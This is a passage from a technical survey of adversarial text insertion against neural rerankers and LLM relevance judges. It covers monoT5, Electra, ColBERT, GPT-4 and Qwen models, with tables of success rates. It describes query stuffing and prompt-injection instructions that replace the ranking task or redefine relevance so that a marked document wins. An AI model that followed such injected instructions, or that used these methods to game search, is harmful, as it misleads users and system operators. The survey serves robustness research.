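| "pertinent" | +30.1 / +28.2 | −1.0 / −1.2 | +15.4 / +14.9 |
| "significant" | +27.1 / +29.2 | +2.0 / −1.0 | +10.8 / +9.9 |
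| "important" | +25.6 / +28.3 | +1.7 / −3.9 | +4.7 / +3.4 |

"relevant:" raises passages far less on models without a prompt than the 63.6 places it raises them on monoT5 base, and Parry and colleagues conclude that their method affects unprompted models less. That holds for the template words but not for inserted words in general. On Electra, which has no prompt for inserted words to imitate, five copies of "pertinent" raise a passage by 30 places, more than any of the 21 phrases does on monoT5 large in 2019. "Important" raises 78% of passages on Electra in 2019 and 79% in 2020, which matches the best success rate of "relevant:" on monoT5.

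The advantage of "relevant:" over the similar phrase "information:" is about as large in models that have never seen the prompt as it is in monoT5 base. The gap is 6.2 places in 2019 and 9.9 in 2020 on monoT5 base, 9.0 and 5.6 on Electra, and 15.6 and 11.4 on ColBERT. Only TAS-B has a smaller gap than monoT5 base in both years. monoT5 base differs from the other models in that both phrases do well on it. Places gained on different models are only roughly comparable, so the prompt could still make a small contribution to the advantage, but a large one is unlikely.

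ColBERT responds the least to the synonyms, and Parry and colleagues attribute this to its scoring rule. For each query token *i*, it finds the passage token *j* with the most similar vector, and adds up these best matches:

$$S(q,d) = \sum_{i} \max_{j} \; q_i \cdot d_j$$

If the other vectors stayed the same, an inserted word could raise this sum only by matching a query token better than everything already in the passage, and it could never lower the sum. Yet inserting "information:" lowers a passage by about ten places, presumably because each vector depends on the surrounding text, so the inserted word also changes its neighbours' vectors. Inserted words can affect scores in this indirect way in every neural ranker.

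### Why an unprompted model responds to fixed words

A reranker can favour certain words whatever the query is, even if it has no template. Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022) demonstrated this in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, using a BERT cross-encoder they had trained to score a relevant document above a non-relevant one. With full access to the model's weights, they used its gradients to search the vocabulary for words that moved documents as far as possible in a list of 100.

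One version of the search produced sets of five words, each used with all 200 queries from ClueWeb09, a collection of web pages. The set that raised documents consisted of "earthquakes", "tornadoes", "childbirth", "Wikipedia" and a misspelling of "Hinduism". A set chosen to lower documents, which included "acceptable", pushed highly ranked ones down by 79 places on average. Random words had much smaller effects, so BERT was not simply reacting to added text.

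None of these words has an obvious connection with relevance, and "acceptable" seems a mild recommendation. Wang and colleagues tested the simplest explanation, that the words correlate with relevant documents in the training data, but found no strong link and found that the words were not common in the collection. They suspect a bias from BERT's original training or from the ranking data, but do not identify the cause.

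These results suggest another explanation for the monoT5 experiments. Any trained neural ranker may have its own set of words that shift its scores for no good reason, and a researcher who tests 21 phrases in 15 settings each is likely to find a few of them. "Relevant:" on base, "important" on 3B and "pertinent" on Electra would then be examples of the same phenomenon. This explanation is rather loose, since it would fit almost any pattern of results, but it does predict the lack of agreement between model sizes.

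Wang and colleagues also found that words had the largest effect at the start of a document, but Parry and colleagues found that words at the end generally raised scores most in the BERT-based models. The two findings may be compatible. If BERT gives extra weight to the opening, a word placed there would raise the score most when found by gradient search and lower it most when picked by hand.

### The case for the prompt

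Parry and colleagues' strongest argument for the prompt's influence comes from the comparison phrases, which have large effects on monoT5 that do not carry over to the other models. They infer that the structure of the prompt has a significant influence. For example, "Information:" gains 57.4 places on monoT5 base in 2019 but loses places on Electra, ColBERT and TAS-B. However, "information" is not in the prompt, so this result does not support the claim that the prompt's vocabulary matters. At best, it is evidence about the template's format.

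Even for the format, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompt. monoT5 and Electra differ in architecture, tokenization, and the tasks used for pre-training and fine-tuning. ColBERT and TAS-B also encode the query and passage separately. Any of these differences could explain why "information:" raises monoT5's scores. T5's original training also used labels ending in a colon to mark the parts of many tasks, so the model might respond to them under any ranking prompt or none.

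RankT5 shows how much fine-tuning alone can change. It starts from the same T5 as monoT5 but learns to output a relevance score directly, without choosing between "true" and "false". Tamber and Lin tested it alongside monoT5 and MiniLM, a small unprompted cross-encoder. The table shows how often an altered passage reached the top five.

| Inserted at the start | monoT5 base | RankT5 base | MiniLM |
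|---|---|---|---|
| The query, in a random passage | 26.6% | 8.5% | 36.9% |
| The query three times, in a random passage | 61.2% | 42.5% | 50.9% |
| A random sentence, in the best passage | 57.3% | 74.4% | 62.5% |

RankT5 is much less susceptible than monoT5 to a single inserted copy of the query, and less affected by an unrelated sentence. On all three tests, monoT5 is closer to MiniLM than to RankT5, although MiniLM has a different architecture and doesn't use monoT5's prompt. A difference in how two models react to inserted text is therefore poor evidence about the prompt. Tamber and Lin did not insert template or label words, so their experiment doesn't test the echo itself.

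A proper test would require fine-tuning the same T5 twice on the same data, using two templates with no words in common, and inserting both sets of words into passages for both models. If the vocabulary matters, each model should respond most to the words of its own template. The 2024 experiments include no such pair, but they show that the two proposed reasons, as Parry and colleagues stated them, lead to wrong predictions for monoT5. A weaker claim is still possible, that fine-tuning gives the string "relevant" a special role in the base model regardless of whether the text calls the passage relevant. This would be consistent with the gain from "irrelevant". Braga and colleagues later looked for signs of such a role in the model's weights.

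### Single words chosen to suit the query

*One Word is Enough*, a January 2026 paper, gives an idea of how much a writer loses by not knowing the query. In it, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues altered passages by a single word derived from the query. They averaged the query words' vectors and chose the vocabulary word closest to that average. The simplest of their three methods inserts this word at the start of the passage. Another replaces the most similar word in the passage with it. The third uses the model's gradients to find 20 promising positions, tries the word in each, and keeps the highest-scoring version.

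Across BERT and monoT5 rerankers, the highest reported success rate is 91%, which the gradient method reached on BERT with the 2019 queries. On monoT5 base, the single-word methods never exceed 65%. Any rise in rank counts as a success, even from 60th to 59th place.

| Method | BERT, 2019 | BERT, 2020 | monoT5, 2019 | monoT5, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word at the start | 57% | 44% | 57% | 50% |
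| Word replaces a similar one | 38% | 31% | 54% | 46% |
| Best of 20 positions | 91% | 87% | 65% | 59% |

The gradient method needs the model's weights, which an ordinary site owner doesn't have. It also keeps the best of 20 attempts, and Karmakar and colleagues did not run the same procedure with a random word, so some of its success may come from the selection rather than the word. Inserting the word at the start involves no such selection and is closer to what a site owner could do.

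On monoT5, that simple method raises passages by an average of 9.2 places in 2019 and 5.6 in 2020. If the averages include the failed attempts, one well-chosen word gains 19% and 11% of the maximum of 49.5 places for a list of 100, compared with 13% and 10% for five copies of "relevant:" on the same model. A writer who knows the query can thus get a similar result with a fifth of the words and nothing that looks like spam.

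The success rates are harder to compare. "Relevant:" raised 78% and 75% of passages, but these were in lists of 1,000 candidates, where scores are closer together and a small improvement more often moves a passage above at least one other.

Karmakar and colleagues also found that passages ranked between about 40th and 80th were the easiest to raise. They suggest that higher passages already score near the maximum and lower ones are too far off topic. Because a success requires a gain of only one place, limited room near the top can't explain why higher passages were harder to raise, but wider gaps between the top scores could.

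## Analysis of what fine-tuning changes in monoT5

monoT5 begins as an ordinary T5 model whose weights fine-tuning then adjusts. If this training gave the prompt's words a special role, subtracting the old weights from the new ones might reveal it. Braga, MacAvaney, Macdonald and Pasi did this for the base size in *Revealing MonoT5's Learning Mechanisms via Prompt-Token Adaptation*, and Braga (2026), in *Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models in Natural Language Processing*, a doctoral thesis, describes the work at length. They did not insert words into any documents, so every link between their findings and the gain from "relevant:" is an inference.

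### Which weights change

For each weight matrix, let Δ be monoT5's values minus T5's. Braga measures the size of Δ in two ways:

$$\|\Delta\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \Delta_{ij}^2}, \qquad \|\Delta\|_{\max} = \max_{i,j} |\Delta_{ij}|$$

The Frobenius norm, on the left, combines all the changes, so a big matrix can get a high value even if each entry changes only slightly. T5-base's embedding table stores 768 numbers for each of 32,128 tokens, which makes it 42 times larger than a typical attention matrix. If every weight in the model changed by the same amount, the table's Frobenius norm would be about 6.5 times higher than that matrix's. The max norm, on the right, takes only the largest change to a single entry, so the size of the matrix matters much less.

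Fine-tuning changes the table of word vectors most on both measures. In the attention and feed-forward layers, which process the vectors, every weight changes by less than 1, and the Frobenius norms stay below 20.

Braga concludes that fine-tuning mostly alters the word vectors and leaves the rest of the model nearly unchanged. But both norms measure absolute change, so the same proportional change would look bigger in the word vectors if their entries were larger than those of the layers to begin with. Small changes in dozens of matrices can also add up, because each layer works on the output of the one before.

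Braga then compares each token's vector before and after training, measuring the distance and the cosine of the angle between the two. Most cosines are close to 1, so most vectors keep nearly the same direction. The vectors for "Query", "Document", "Relevant", "true", "false" and the colon shift the most. "Document" turns the furthest, possibly because it marks where the query ends.

The template words also appear in every training example, always in the same role, while most other words appear in only a few. Fine-tuning would probably have moved the template words' vectors a lot even if the change made little difference to the model's scores. A large shift is therefore a reason to look more closely at a word, but it doesn't show that the word affects the score.

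### One vector for reading and answering

T5 uses the same table of token vectors for input and output. The encoder looks up the same vector for a token whether it comes from the template or from a web page. Position and context only make a difference in the layers that follow. If training changes the vector for the colon after "Relevant", it changes the vector for every colon in every document.

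The output works in the opposite direction. The decoder produces a final vector *h*, and a word's raw score is, up to a constant factor, the dot product of *h* with that word's vector *e*. For monoT5's score this gives

$$z_{\text{true}} - z_{\text{false}} \;\propto\; h \cdot (e_{\text{true}} - e_{\text{false}})$$

Training can therefore improve the answers by changing how the model computes *h*, or by moving the vectors for "true" and "false". If training moves these vectors, the encoder also receives the new vector for "true" whenever a document contains that word.

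This makes an echo possible, but it doesn't determine the direction of the effect. The inserted vector passes through the whole encoder and decoder before it influences *h*, and the result need not point towards *e*<sub>true</sub>. In the 2024 experiments, "true" lowered the average passage on the base model even though its vector is one of those that moved the most, so sharing a vector with the prompt is not enough to raise a document.

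### "Relevant" and "relevant"

The monoT5 template of Nogueira and colleagues ends in "Relevant:" with a capital R. Parry and colleagues print their inserted phrases in lower case, as "relevant:", and also write the template's word that way when describing T5 rerankers, so they probably didn't consider the difference important. It is important for an explanation based on shared vectors, because the shared table helps only if the inserted word and the template word are the same token.

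"Relevant" and "relevant" are almost certainly different tokens. The documentation of PaddleNLP, a software library that includes T5, lists lower-casing as an option that is off by default, so the software normally keeps capitals when it converts text to tokens. This evidence is indirect, and looking up both words in T5's vocabulary would settle the question. If the tokens differ, the inserted "relevant" didn't use the vector that Braga found had moved. The exact string "Relevant:" occurs only in the flea example.

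In Hugging Face's *nci nq t5 naive*, a dataset of search queries already converted to T5 tokens, "query:" becomes one token for the word and one for the colon. The colon in "relevant:" or "information:" is therefore the same token as the colon in the template, whatever the case of the word before it. This could help explain why phrases with a colon, including "information:", have an advantage on monoT5 base. However, colons are common in web passages, so monoT5 also saw many in training that were unrelated to the template.

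Of the words in the 2024 experiments, only "true", "false" and the colon can be matched with some confidence to vectors that Braga found to have moved.

"Relevant" and "relevant" may still have a weaker link. T5 probably gave the two words similar vectors before fine-tuning, since they mean the same thing, and the altered layers might respond to both. The simplest test would be to insert each form into the same passages and compare the shifts in log-odds. Parry and colleagues also never inserted "Query:" or "Document:", so their experiments left out the word whose vector changed direction the most.

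### Training only the prompt's vectors

Braga trained only the shifted vectors to test whether they matter. The model, Light-MonoT5, starts from T5 and keeps every weight fixed except the vectors for "Query", "Document", "Relevant", "true", "false", the colon and the marker that ends a text. These vectors contain 7 × 768 = 5,376 numbers, about 0.002% of the 223 million in the base model. Training otherwise followed the original procedure, with 100,000 steps of 128 examples each. It was only about 1.5 times faster than full fine-tuning because every example still passes through the whole network.

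Braga tested each version on the top 100 BM25 candidates for each query. The table gives nDCG@10 for the 2019 and 2020 TREC queries and for DL Hard, a set of difficult queries on the same passages.

| Vectors trained | 2019 | 2020 | DL Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (T5 as it was) | 0.343 | 0.231 | 0.110 |
| End marker | 0.363 | 0.255 | 0.135 |
| "true" and "false" | 0.457 | 0.381 | 0.164 |
| "Relevant" | 0.547 | 0.446 | 0.243 |
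| "Document" | 0.555 | 0.516 | 0.298 |
| "Query" | 0.610 | 0.582 | 0.335 |
| "Query" and "Document" | 0.669 | 0.609 | 0.351 |
| "Query", "Document" and "Relevant" | 0.681 | 0.617 | 0.344 |
| All seven | 0.694 | 0.625 | 0.350 |
| All weights (monoT5) | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.400 |
| *BM25 without reranking* | *0.479* | *0.494* | *0.274* |

Without fine-tuning, T5 makes the BM25 ranking much worse. Changing only the 768 numbers for "Query" makes it beat BM25 on all three sets, and on the 2019 queries it achieves three quarters of the improvement from full fine-tuning. So few numbers cannot hold much knowledge about relevance. Changing them more likely activates abilities that T5 already had, since its developers had also trained it on tasks such as question answering. Nogueira and colleagues designed monoT5 to tie relevance to familiar output words, hoping this would let the model use what it had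 learned before.

The label words are the least useful part of the prompt. When only "true" and "false" are trained, the model stays below BM25 everywhere, and "Relevant" is less useful than "Query" or "Document". Braga suggests that language models depend heavily on the first words of an instruction, and "Query" comes first in the template. These results don't show that "Relevant" is the word that controls the score, although the gain from "relevant:" might suggest it.

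#### How close Light-MonoT5 comes

On the 2019 queries, the version with all seven vectors is 0.007 behind monoT5 and passes a statistical test of equivalence. The gap is 0.054 on the 2020 queries and 0.050 on DL Hard, and neither result passes that test. The seven vectors provide 97% of monoT5's improvement over BM25 in 2019, 71% in 2020 and 60% on DL Hard. The thesis nevertheless concludes that Light-MonoT5 matches monoT5 on these collections.

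Braga also calls the two models equivalent on several collections from other fields, such as medicine and science, but the results table shows only that a t-test found no significant difference. With a few dozen queries, such a test can easily miss a real gap. The scores are close on some collections (0.723 against 0.725 on COVID-19 queries) and further apart on others (0.354 against 0.386 on financial questions). The small version of Light-MonoT5 trails the small monoT5 by 0.100 on the 2020 queries.

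Light-MonoT5's weakness is clearer with a stronger first-stage retriever. TCT-ColBERT, which compares vectors of the query and the passage, scores 0.718, 0.683 and 0.371 on the three sets without reranking. Reranking with Light-MonoT5 lowers these scores to 0.710, 0.635 and 0.360. Full monoT5 improves the ranking on the 2020 and DL Hard queries and leaves it almost unchanged on the 2019 queries. The changes that fine-tuning makes to the rest of the network may be small, but they matter when the candidates are already good.

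#### Other ways to train the same ability

Training all 32,128 word vectors gives 0.698, 0.640 and 0.343, hardly better than training only seven. Nearly all the gain from training word vectors therefore comes from the vectors for the prompt's tokens, which supports Braga's reading of the shifts.

T5 can learn to rerank about equally well by changing the prompt's vectors or by changing how its layers process them, so a reranker doesn't have to store relevance in those vectors. Braga also tried LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to the layers. LoRA trained 885,000 parameters without changing any word vector. It scored 0.675, 0.630 and 0.355, slightly behind Light-MonoT5 on the 2019 set and slightly ahead on the other two. Nijasure, Chowdhury and Allan (2025) used LoRA to turn three much larger language models into rerankers and compared the contributions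 of their attention and feed-forward components. This leaves open whether such models could also learn to rerank through changes to their word vectors.

In another variant, Braga replaced "Query", "Document" and "Relevant" with three new tokens and trained those. This variant scored 0.647 on the 2019 queries. Braga describes this as on par with monoT5 and takes it as a sign that the words' meanings are not critical. But the score is 0.054 below monoT5 and 0.034 below the version that trains the three ordinary words, so their original meanings seem to help a little. Even so, training tokens with no prior meaning raises T5's score from 0.343 to 0.647, which closes most of the gap to monoT5. This matters for insertions because ordinary text on a web page could not contain the new tokens. A model that takes so little compute to train would also be a convenient test bed for repairs.

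### Relevance or passage quality

If seven vectors are nearly enough for reranking, full fine-tuning must use the other 223 million weights for something else, or for very little. Braga hypothesises that monoT5 mainly learns to recognise informative, well-formed passages that could answer some query, and that T5 could already match a passage to a query before this training.

The measure of quality comes from a model called QT5. Chang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Passage Quality Estimation for Static Pruning*, define a passage's quality as how likely it is to be relevant to any query at all. QT5 is in effect monoT5 without the query. They fine-tuned T5 on MS MARCO's relevant and non-relevant passages, with "Document: *text* Relevant:" as the input and "true" or "false" again as the answer. One of their examples is a seller's page for a 1993 electric guitar, in which the paragraph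 that names the model and its features is valuable and the paragraph about bumps and bruises is not.

Chang and colleagues tested whether QT5 could tell passages with a known relevant query from the rest of the collection. It reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning that a random passage with a known relevant query outscores a random passage without one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No other method they tried exceeded 0.56. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because some passages counted as worthless would answer questions nobody in the dataset asked. Bing had also already selected MS MARCO's passages, which probably removed much of the worst text.

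The signal is strong enough to be useful. Removing the 25% of passages with the lowest QT5 scores left search quality statistically equivalent for all four search systems that Chang and colleagues tested, whereas removing 10% or 15% at random often reduced it.

#### The pruning test

Braga used QT5 to remove up to 70% of the passages before the first-stage search, then reranked what was left with Light-MonoT5. If full monoT5 is better because it recognises poor passages, Light-MonoT5 should match it once those passages are gone. On the 2019 queries, the base and large versions of Light-MonoT5 showed no significant difference from monoT5 after QT5 had removed half the collection. The results on DL Hard were similar, especially for the base model. Braga concludes that monoT5 learns to classify passage quality rather than relevance to the query.

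This conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports. On the 2019 queries, Light-MonoT5 had already matched monoT5 without any pruning, so there was no gap for the pruning to close. DL Hard is a better test because Light-MonoT5 base started about 0.05 behind there, but much of that gap could remain even if the results after pruning are "not significantly different". A useful control would have been to remove passages at random, or to rerank the same pruned collection with both models and see whether only Light-MonoT5 benefits.

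The strong form of the hypothesis also conflicts with the insertion experiments. A model that scored passages only on quality would give a passage the same score for every query. In Tamber and Lin's tests, adding copies of the query to the start of a random passage often moved the passage into monoT5's top five. Repeating the query does not improve the passage's quality, so monoT5 must be responding to the match with the query.

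A more modest version is plausible, in which monoT5's score depends on both the passage's match to the query and its quality, and full fine-tuning improves the score as a measure of quality more than as a measure of the match. BM25 candidates already share words with the query, so quality could considerably affect their order. Ranking the same candidates by QT5's score alone would show how much of monoT5's success quality can account for, but Braga does not report this.

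### Why a quality score would suit a fixed insertion

Suppose, as a simplification, that monoT5's log-odds were the sum of a match term and a quality term:

$$z_{\text{true}} - z_{\text{false}} \approx m(q, d) + g(d)$$

The match *m* depends on the query *q* and the document *d*, but the quality *g* depends only on the document. A writer who doesn't know the query can't reliably raise *m*. But if a phrase raises *g*, it raises the document's score by the same amount for every query, so the writer can insert it without knowing the query.

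This would explain several results that the prompt's vocabulary can't, such as the gains from "information:" on monoT5 and from "important" and "pertinent" on Electra, which has no prompt. On this view, the weakness comes from the training data and the task, and changing the prompt's wording would do little to remove it.

Other results fit this explanation less well. All four sizes of monoT5 learned from the same passages, so their estimates of quality should be similar, yet the most effective phrase is different at each size. Adding five copies of "relevant:" to the start of a paragraph also makes it worse, and Braga names repetition as one of the signs of poor text that QT5 detects. For the explanation to hold, the insertion would have to exploit mistakes in the model's estimate of quality, and these mistakes may differ between models.

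If "relevant:" works through a quality term, it should also raise QT5's scores, and in monoT5 it should shift a given passage's log-odds by about the same amount for any query. If it works through the altered prompt vectors, "Relevant:" with a capital should do better than "relevant:", and the difference should also appear in Light-MonoT5, where the lower-case word still has its original T5 vector. It would also help to repeat Braga's analysis, which covers only the base model, on the 3B model, where "relevant:" gained almost nothing. If the same vectors moved just as far there, their movement could not by itself explain why the phrase works on the base model.

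## Experiments on large language models that judge or rank documents

monoT5 does a single job that it learned from a single dataset, whereas many newer search systems rerank with general-purpose large language models. Researchers have tried to mislead these models with three kinds of inserted text that are easy to confuse.

Parry and colleagues inserted label and template words, such as "true" and "relevant:", which make no claim about the page. To choose these words, the writer has to know the prompt but not the query. A writer who adds query words instead has to guess what people will type, but can ignore the prompt. Query words are also legitimate evidence, since a page that answers a question usually shares some words with it. Statements and instructions are whole sentences about the verdict, such as a claim that the page answers the question or an order to rank it first. They can work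 without the query, and sometimes without the exact prompt, but only if the model accepts claims or follows instructions inside a document.

An instruction to rank a page first can affect a model's ranking even if the word "relevant" does not, and the reverse is also possible. The success of such an instruction is therefore not evidence that the word alone raises a page's score.

### Label words in yes/no rerankers

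Nobody appears to have published a test that repeats the monoT5 insertions on the yes/no rerankers of 2025 or 2026. The obvious next experiment would insert "yes" or "true", and an unrelated word of the same length for comparison, into documents scored by a pointwise reranker built from a recent large language model.

This gap matters because people use such rerankers. *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025) describes a question-answering system that scores each document by the likelihood of "Yes" and discards every document below 0.5. With this cut-off, a document's score matters as well as its rank. A log-odds shift of 1.93, the largest in the flea example, would raise a document's score from 0.20 to 0.63, so the system would keep it as material for its answer. It is unknown whether a "yes" in the text causes any such shift in a large language model.

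Newer prompts still use the old label words. A prompt in *Beyond Polarization* (August 2026) defines "true" and "false", then has the model write a short reason followed by "Answer:" and one of the two words. The document comes last in this prompt, so a page could end with an invented reason and a verdict in the required format. But the model's verdict directly follows its own reason, which should make it less likely to simply repeat the page's verdict. This would not help if the page had already misled the model's reasoning.

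The closest published test uses a reranker without label words. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, to score one passage at a time, replacing the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a number. They inserted queries and unrelated sentences into passages, but no words from the prompt. With the query inserted, passages that human assessors had graded 0 moved to first place among 100 candidates in 3.1% of cases.

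An unrelated sentence raised the score of a perfectly relevant passage in 21.1% of cases. This rate is a useful baseline for testing label words, since their success rate means little without a comparison phrase.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that large language models used to judge answers, rather than documents, sometimes accepted an answer that consisted only of an opener such as "Solution" or a single colon. This gives some reason to test whether relevance-label words raise a document's score in prompted rerankers.

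### Query words and relevance judges

Much of the evidence on single documents concerns LLM relevance judges, which grade passages so that researchers need fewer human assessors. Like a pointwise reranker, a judge takes one query and one passage as input, but it usually outputs a grade from 0 to 3.

Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) tested nine judges from four companies in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, presented in December 2024. The judges, all from 2023 or 2024, were Claude 3 Haiku and Opus from Anthropic, Command-R and Command-R+ from Cohere, the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 from Meta, and GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI.

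The researchers first found the problem in ordinary judging, using 4,222 passages for 129 queries from TREC 2021 and 2022 that human assessors had already graded. The assessors considered 33% of the passages relevant, while GPT-4 with the simplest prompt accepted 53%. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it rightly rejected.

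#### Adding the query to useless text

To test whether query words caused the errors, Alaofi and colleagues added them to irrelevant text. For each of the 53 queries from 2021, they made a nonsense passage of 100 words drawn at random from a collection of English texts. For each combination of model and prompt, they also took 50 real passages that both the human assessors and the model had graded 0. Into each passage they inserted either the whole query at a random point or its words one by one at different points. The correct grade is always 0, so the mean absolute error they report is the average grade.

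Each judge used three prompts. The basic prompt describes the four grades and asks for a number, while the rationale prompt asks for an explanation first. The utility prompt tells the model to imagine writing a report, and to rate the passage's trustworthiness and its match to the searcher's intent before choosing a grade.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave the top grade to about 26% of the nonsense passages that contained the whole query. Those top grades alone would produce an average grade of 0.78. GPT-4 made fewer such mistakes when the query's words were scattered or when it was given either of the other two prompts. But all three prompts define the grades in almost the same words and differ mainly in the procedure they ask for, so comparing them does not test the effect of the prompt's vocabulary.

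Real passages misled the judges more than nonsense did. Most of GPT-4's inflated grades were only 1, which means that a passage is on topic but doesn't contain an answer. A passage that came up in a search and now contains the query word for word arguably fits that description, so part of this error is open to dispute. The selection of passages was also unfavorable to the judges, because each had already graded these passages 0 and an edit could only raise the grade or leave it unchanged. The experiment had no neutral insertion for comparison.

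GPT-4o was the hardest to fool, especially with nonsense. Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, those that agreed better with human assessors also tended to make fewer errors of this kind (correlation −0.68). The basic prompt didn't fit this pattern well, because it produced good agreement with the assessors but left the judges considerably easier to fool.

#### Words without an answer, and an answer without the words

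Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, came closer to separating the query's words from its meaning. They tested four small open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B) by adding one sentence to the start of passages that both the assessors and the model had graded as non-relevant. One version answered the query without any of its main words, another was a fixed, neutral sentence that listed the query's words as an example of words grouped together, and the last was the query itself.

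When a passage began with a real answer, most of the models graded it 1 or 2 and rarely 3. The list of words raised Gemma's grades about as much but left most of Qwen's at 0. The bare query had the largest effect. Gemma gave the top grade to most passages that opened with it, and so graded a repeated question higher than an answer worded differently from the query. Yu and colleagues conclude that the full query can override a model's judgment "in most cases", but they also report that Mistral and Qwen were fairly robust.

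In the same study, when the judges could choose only between relevant and non-relevant, every model gave its answer an average probability above 95%, whether the answer was right or wrong. Keeping only high-confidence answers would therefore not filter out the mistaken ones. Pointwise reranking relies on these same probabilities.

#### Random web passages

Tamber and Lin found much less of a problem with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 8B. Using a prompt from Alaofi and colleagues, they repeated the test used on monoT5, in which random web passages open with copies of the query. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o never gave such a passage a score of 2 or 3, and Llama did so in at most 2.1% of cases. The one exception was passages of scrambled words that ended with the query's main words, which Llama scored 2 or 3 in 22.3% of cases.

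The choice of passages probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. A random web passage is usually unrelated to the query, so a judge can easily detect that the query does not belong there. The real passages in the other two experiments came from search results for the same query, so they were often related to it. The choice of models matters too, because GPT-4o did well in both studies that included it, and most of the striking failures came from GPT-4 and Gemma.

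The same insertions worked far more often on the retrievers that supply a reranker's candidates. Tamber and Lin tested five embedding models, which are retrievers like TAS-B. A random passage that opened with one copy of the query reached the top five of the whole collection in 0% to 4.3% of cases for four models and 18.4% for the fifth. With three copies, the range was 34% to 47%. Repeating the query made no difference with GPT-4o.

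### A claim copied from the prompt

Alaofi and colleagues also ran the experiment on large language models that comes closest to testing template words. They added a sentence to the start of the same nonsense and non-relevant passages, claiming that the passage is devoted to the query and answers it exactly. They call this sentence an instruction, although it only describes the passage. It copies the definition of the top grade in their own prompts word for word.

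The claim worked less well than the query's words did. All the larger judges except Command-R+ still graded every nonsense passage 0, and their errors on the non-relevant passages were fairly small. The figures for the smallest models are less reliable. About half of Claude 3 Haiku's responses to the nonsense passages contained no usable grade, and the researchers left those out of its average.

This is only mild evidence against the idea that repeating a prompt's wording is enough to control a large language model's verdict. Nobody tested the same claim in different words, so the effect of the copied wording can't be separated from the effect of the claim. Nonsense is also an easy case, since a claim to contain the exact answer is plainly false when the text around it makes no sense.

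The experiment did not include label words either. These judges answer with a digit, so the equivalent of inserting "true" would be inserting "3". None of these experiments deliberately inserted digits. Digits appear on web pages for many other reasons, and a judge that copied them into its scores would make errors on ordinary text.

### Unrelated sentences in relevant passages

Any inserted phrase also makes a passage longer and less coherent, and how much this lowers the score varies by model. Tamber and Lin also gave the judges relevant passages with one random sentence added at different positions. The table shows how often the judges still gave a high grade and how often two rerankers still placed the altered copy in the top five.

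| Model and outcome | Sentence at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, grade 3 | 53.2% | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o, grade 2 or 3 | 97.9% | 94.6% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, grade 3 | 22.6% | 25.1% | 17.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, grade 2 or 3 | 59.5% | 70.8% | 59.8% |
| monoT5 base, top five | 57.3% | 84.7% | 96.9% |
| RankT5 base, top five | 74.4% | 85.4% | 97.3% |

An unrelated sentence affects both rerankers much less at the end than at the start. GPT-4o gives the top grade most often when the sentence comes first, and adding a second unrelated sentence at the start raises the share of top grades slightly, to 55.7%. Tamber and Lin have no explanation for this.

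They describe the judges as highly vulnerable to such sentences, but the table does not fully support that. On the TREC scale, a 2 is the correct grade for a passage whose answer is buried in other text, and the altered passages still contained whatever made them relevant. Only the top grades look like errors. Even for those, the main results omit the grades that the same passages received before the insertion, so they can't show how often the sentence changed the grade. GPT-4o gave the top grade to 93% to 100% of the passages it had written itself, despite the extra sentence, perhaps because these passages were better answers to begin with.

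monoT5 lowers a document's score when unrelated text appears at the start, so an inserted label word or instruction has to make up for that loss before it can raise the score. The loss seems to be small when GPT-4o is the judge, which would make it easier to raise a score by inserting such text.

### Instructions in comparative ranking

In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions inside one document could decide the outcome of pairwise, setwise and listwise ranking, in which the model compares documents with one another.

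Two sets of instructions, neither of which depends on the query, mark the document with an unusual string. One set replaces the task, so that the model looks for the marked document instead of the relevant one. The other keeps the task but redefines relevance, so that the marked document counts as the most relevant whatever it contains. Only replacing the task requires some knowledge of the expected answer, such as the letters the model chooses between. The text that redefines relevance can be the same for all three ranking methods.

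The experiments used passages from TREC 2019 and 2020, in pairs or in groups of four with different relevance grades. Qian and colleagues recorded the model's choice, then added the instructions to a passage the model had not chosen, and asked again. An attempt succeeded if the model now picked that passage or, in listwise ranking, put it first.

In February 2026, Yin, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments with the same eight models and several others (*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*). The table shows their success rates for 2019, with the instructions at the end of the passage. Each cell gives the rate for replacing the task, then the rate for redefining relevance.

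| Model | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% / 3% | 73% / 71% | 30% / 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% / 8% | 87% / 84% | 22% / 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% / 95% | 90% / 96% | 55% / 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% / 71% | 95% / 91% | 93% / 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 55% / 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 40% / 100% |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4% / 3% | 6% / 5% | no valid output |

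In pairwise and setwise ranking, the replication's results differ from the original ones by less than six percentage points on average, but a few differ by much more. For example, redefining relevance changed 27% of Qwen3-8B's pairwise choices in the original study and 8% in the replication.

The original listwise results for replacing the task are unreliable because an error in the inserted text led to invalid outputs. The success rate counts only valid outputs, so the original 95% for Gemma-3-27B was based on 256 responses. With corrected instructions, Yin and colleagues obtained 3,815 valid responses and a success rate of 93%.

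Neither study reports how often a neutral insertion of the same length changes the model's choice. That comparison is needed to interpret the low rates, though not the near-perfect ones, because the model's choices are unstable even without an insertion. In the judging experiments of Yu and colleagues, swapping the order of two passages reversed the preference in 24% to 45% of pairs.

#### Model size

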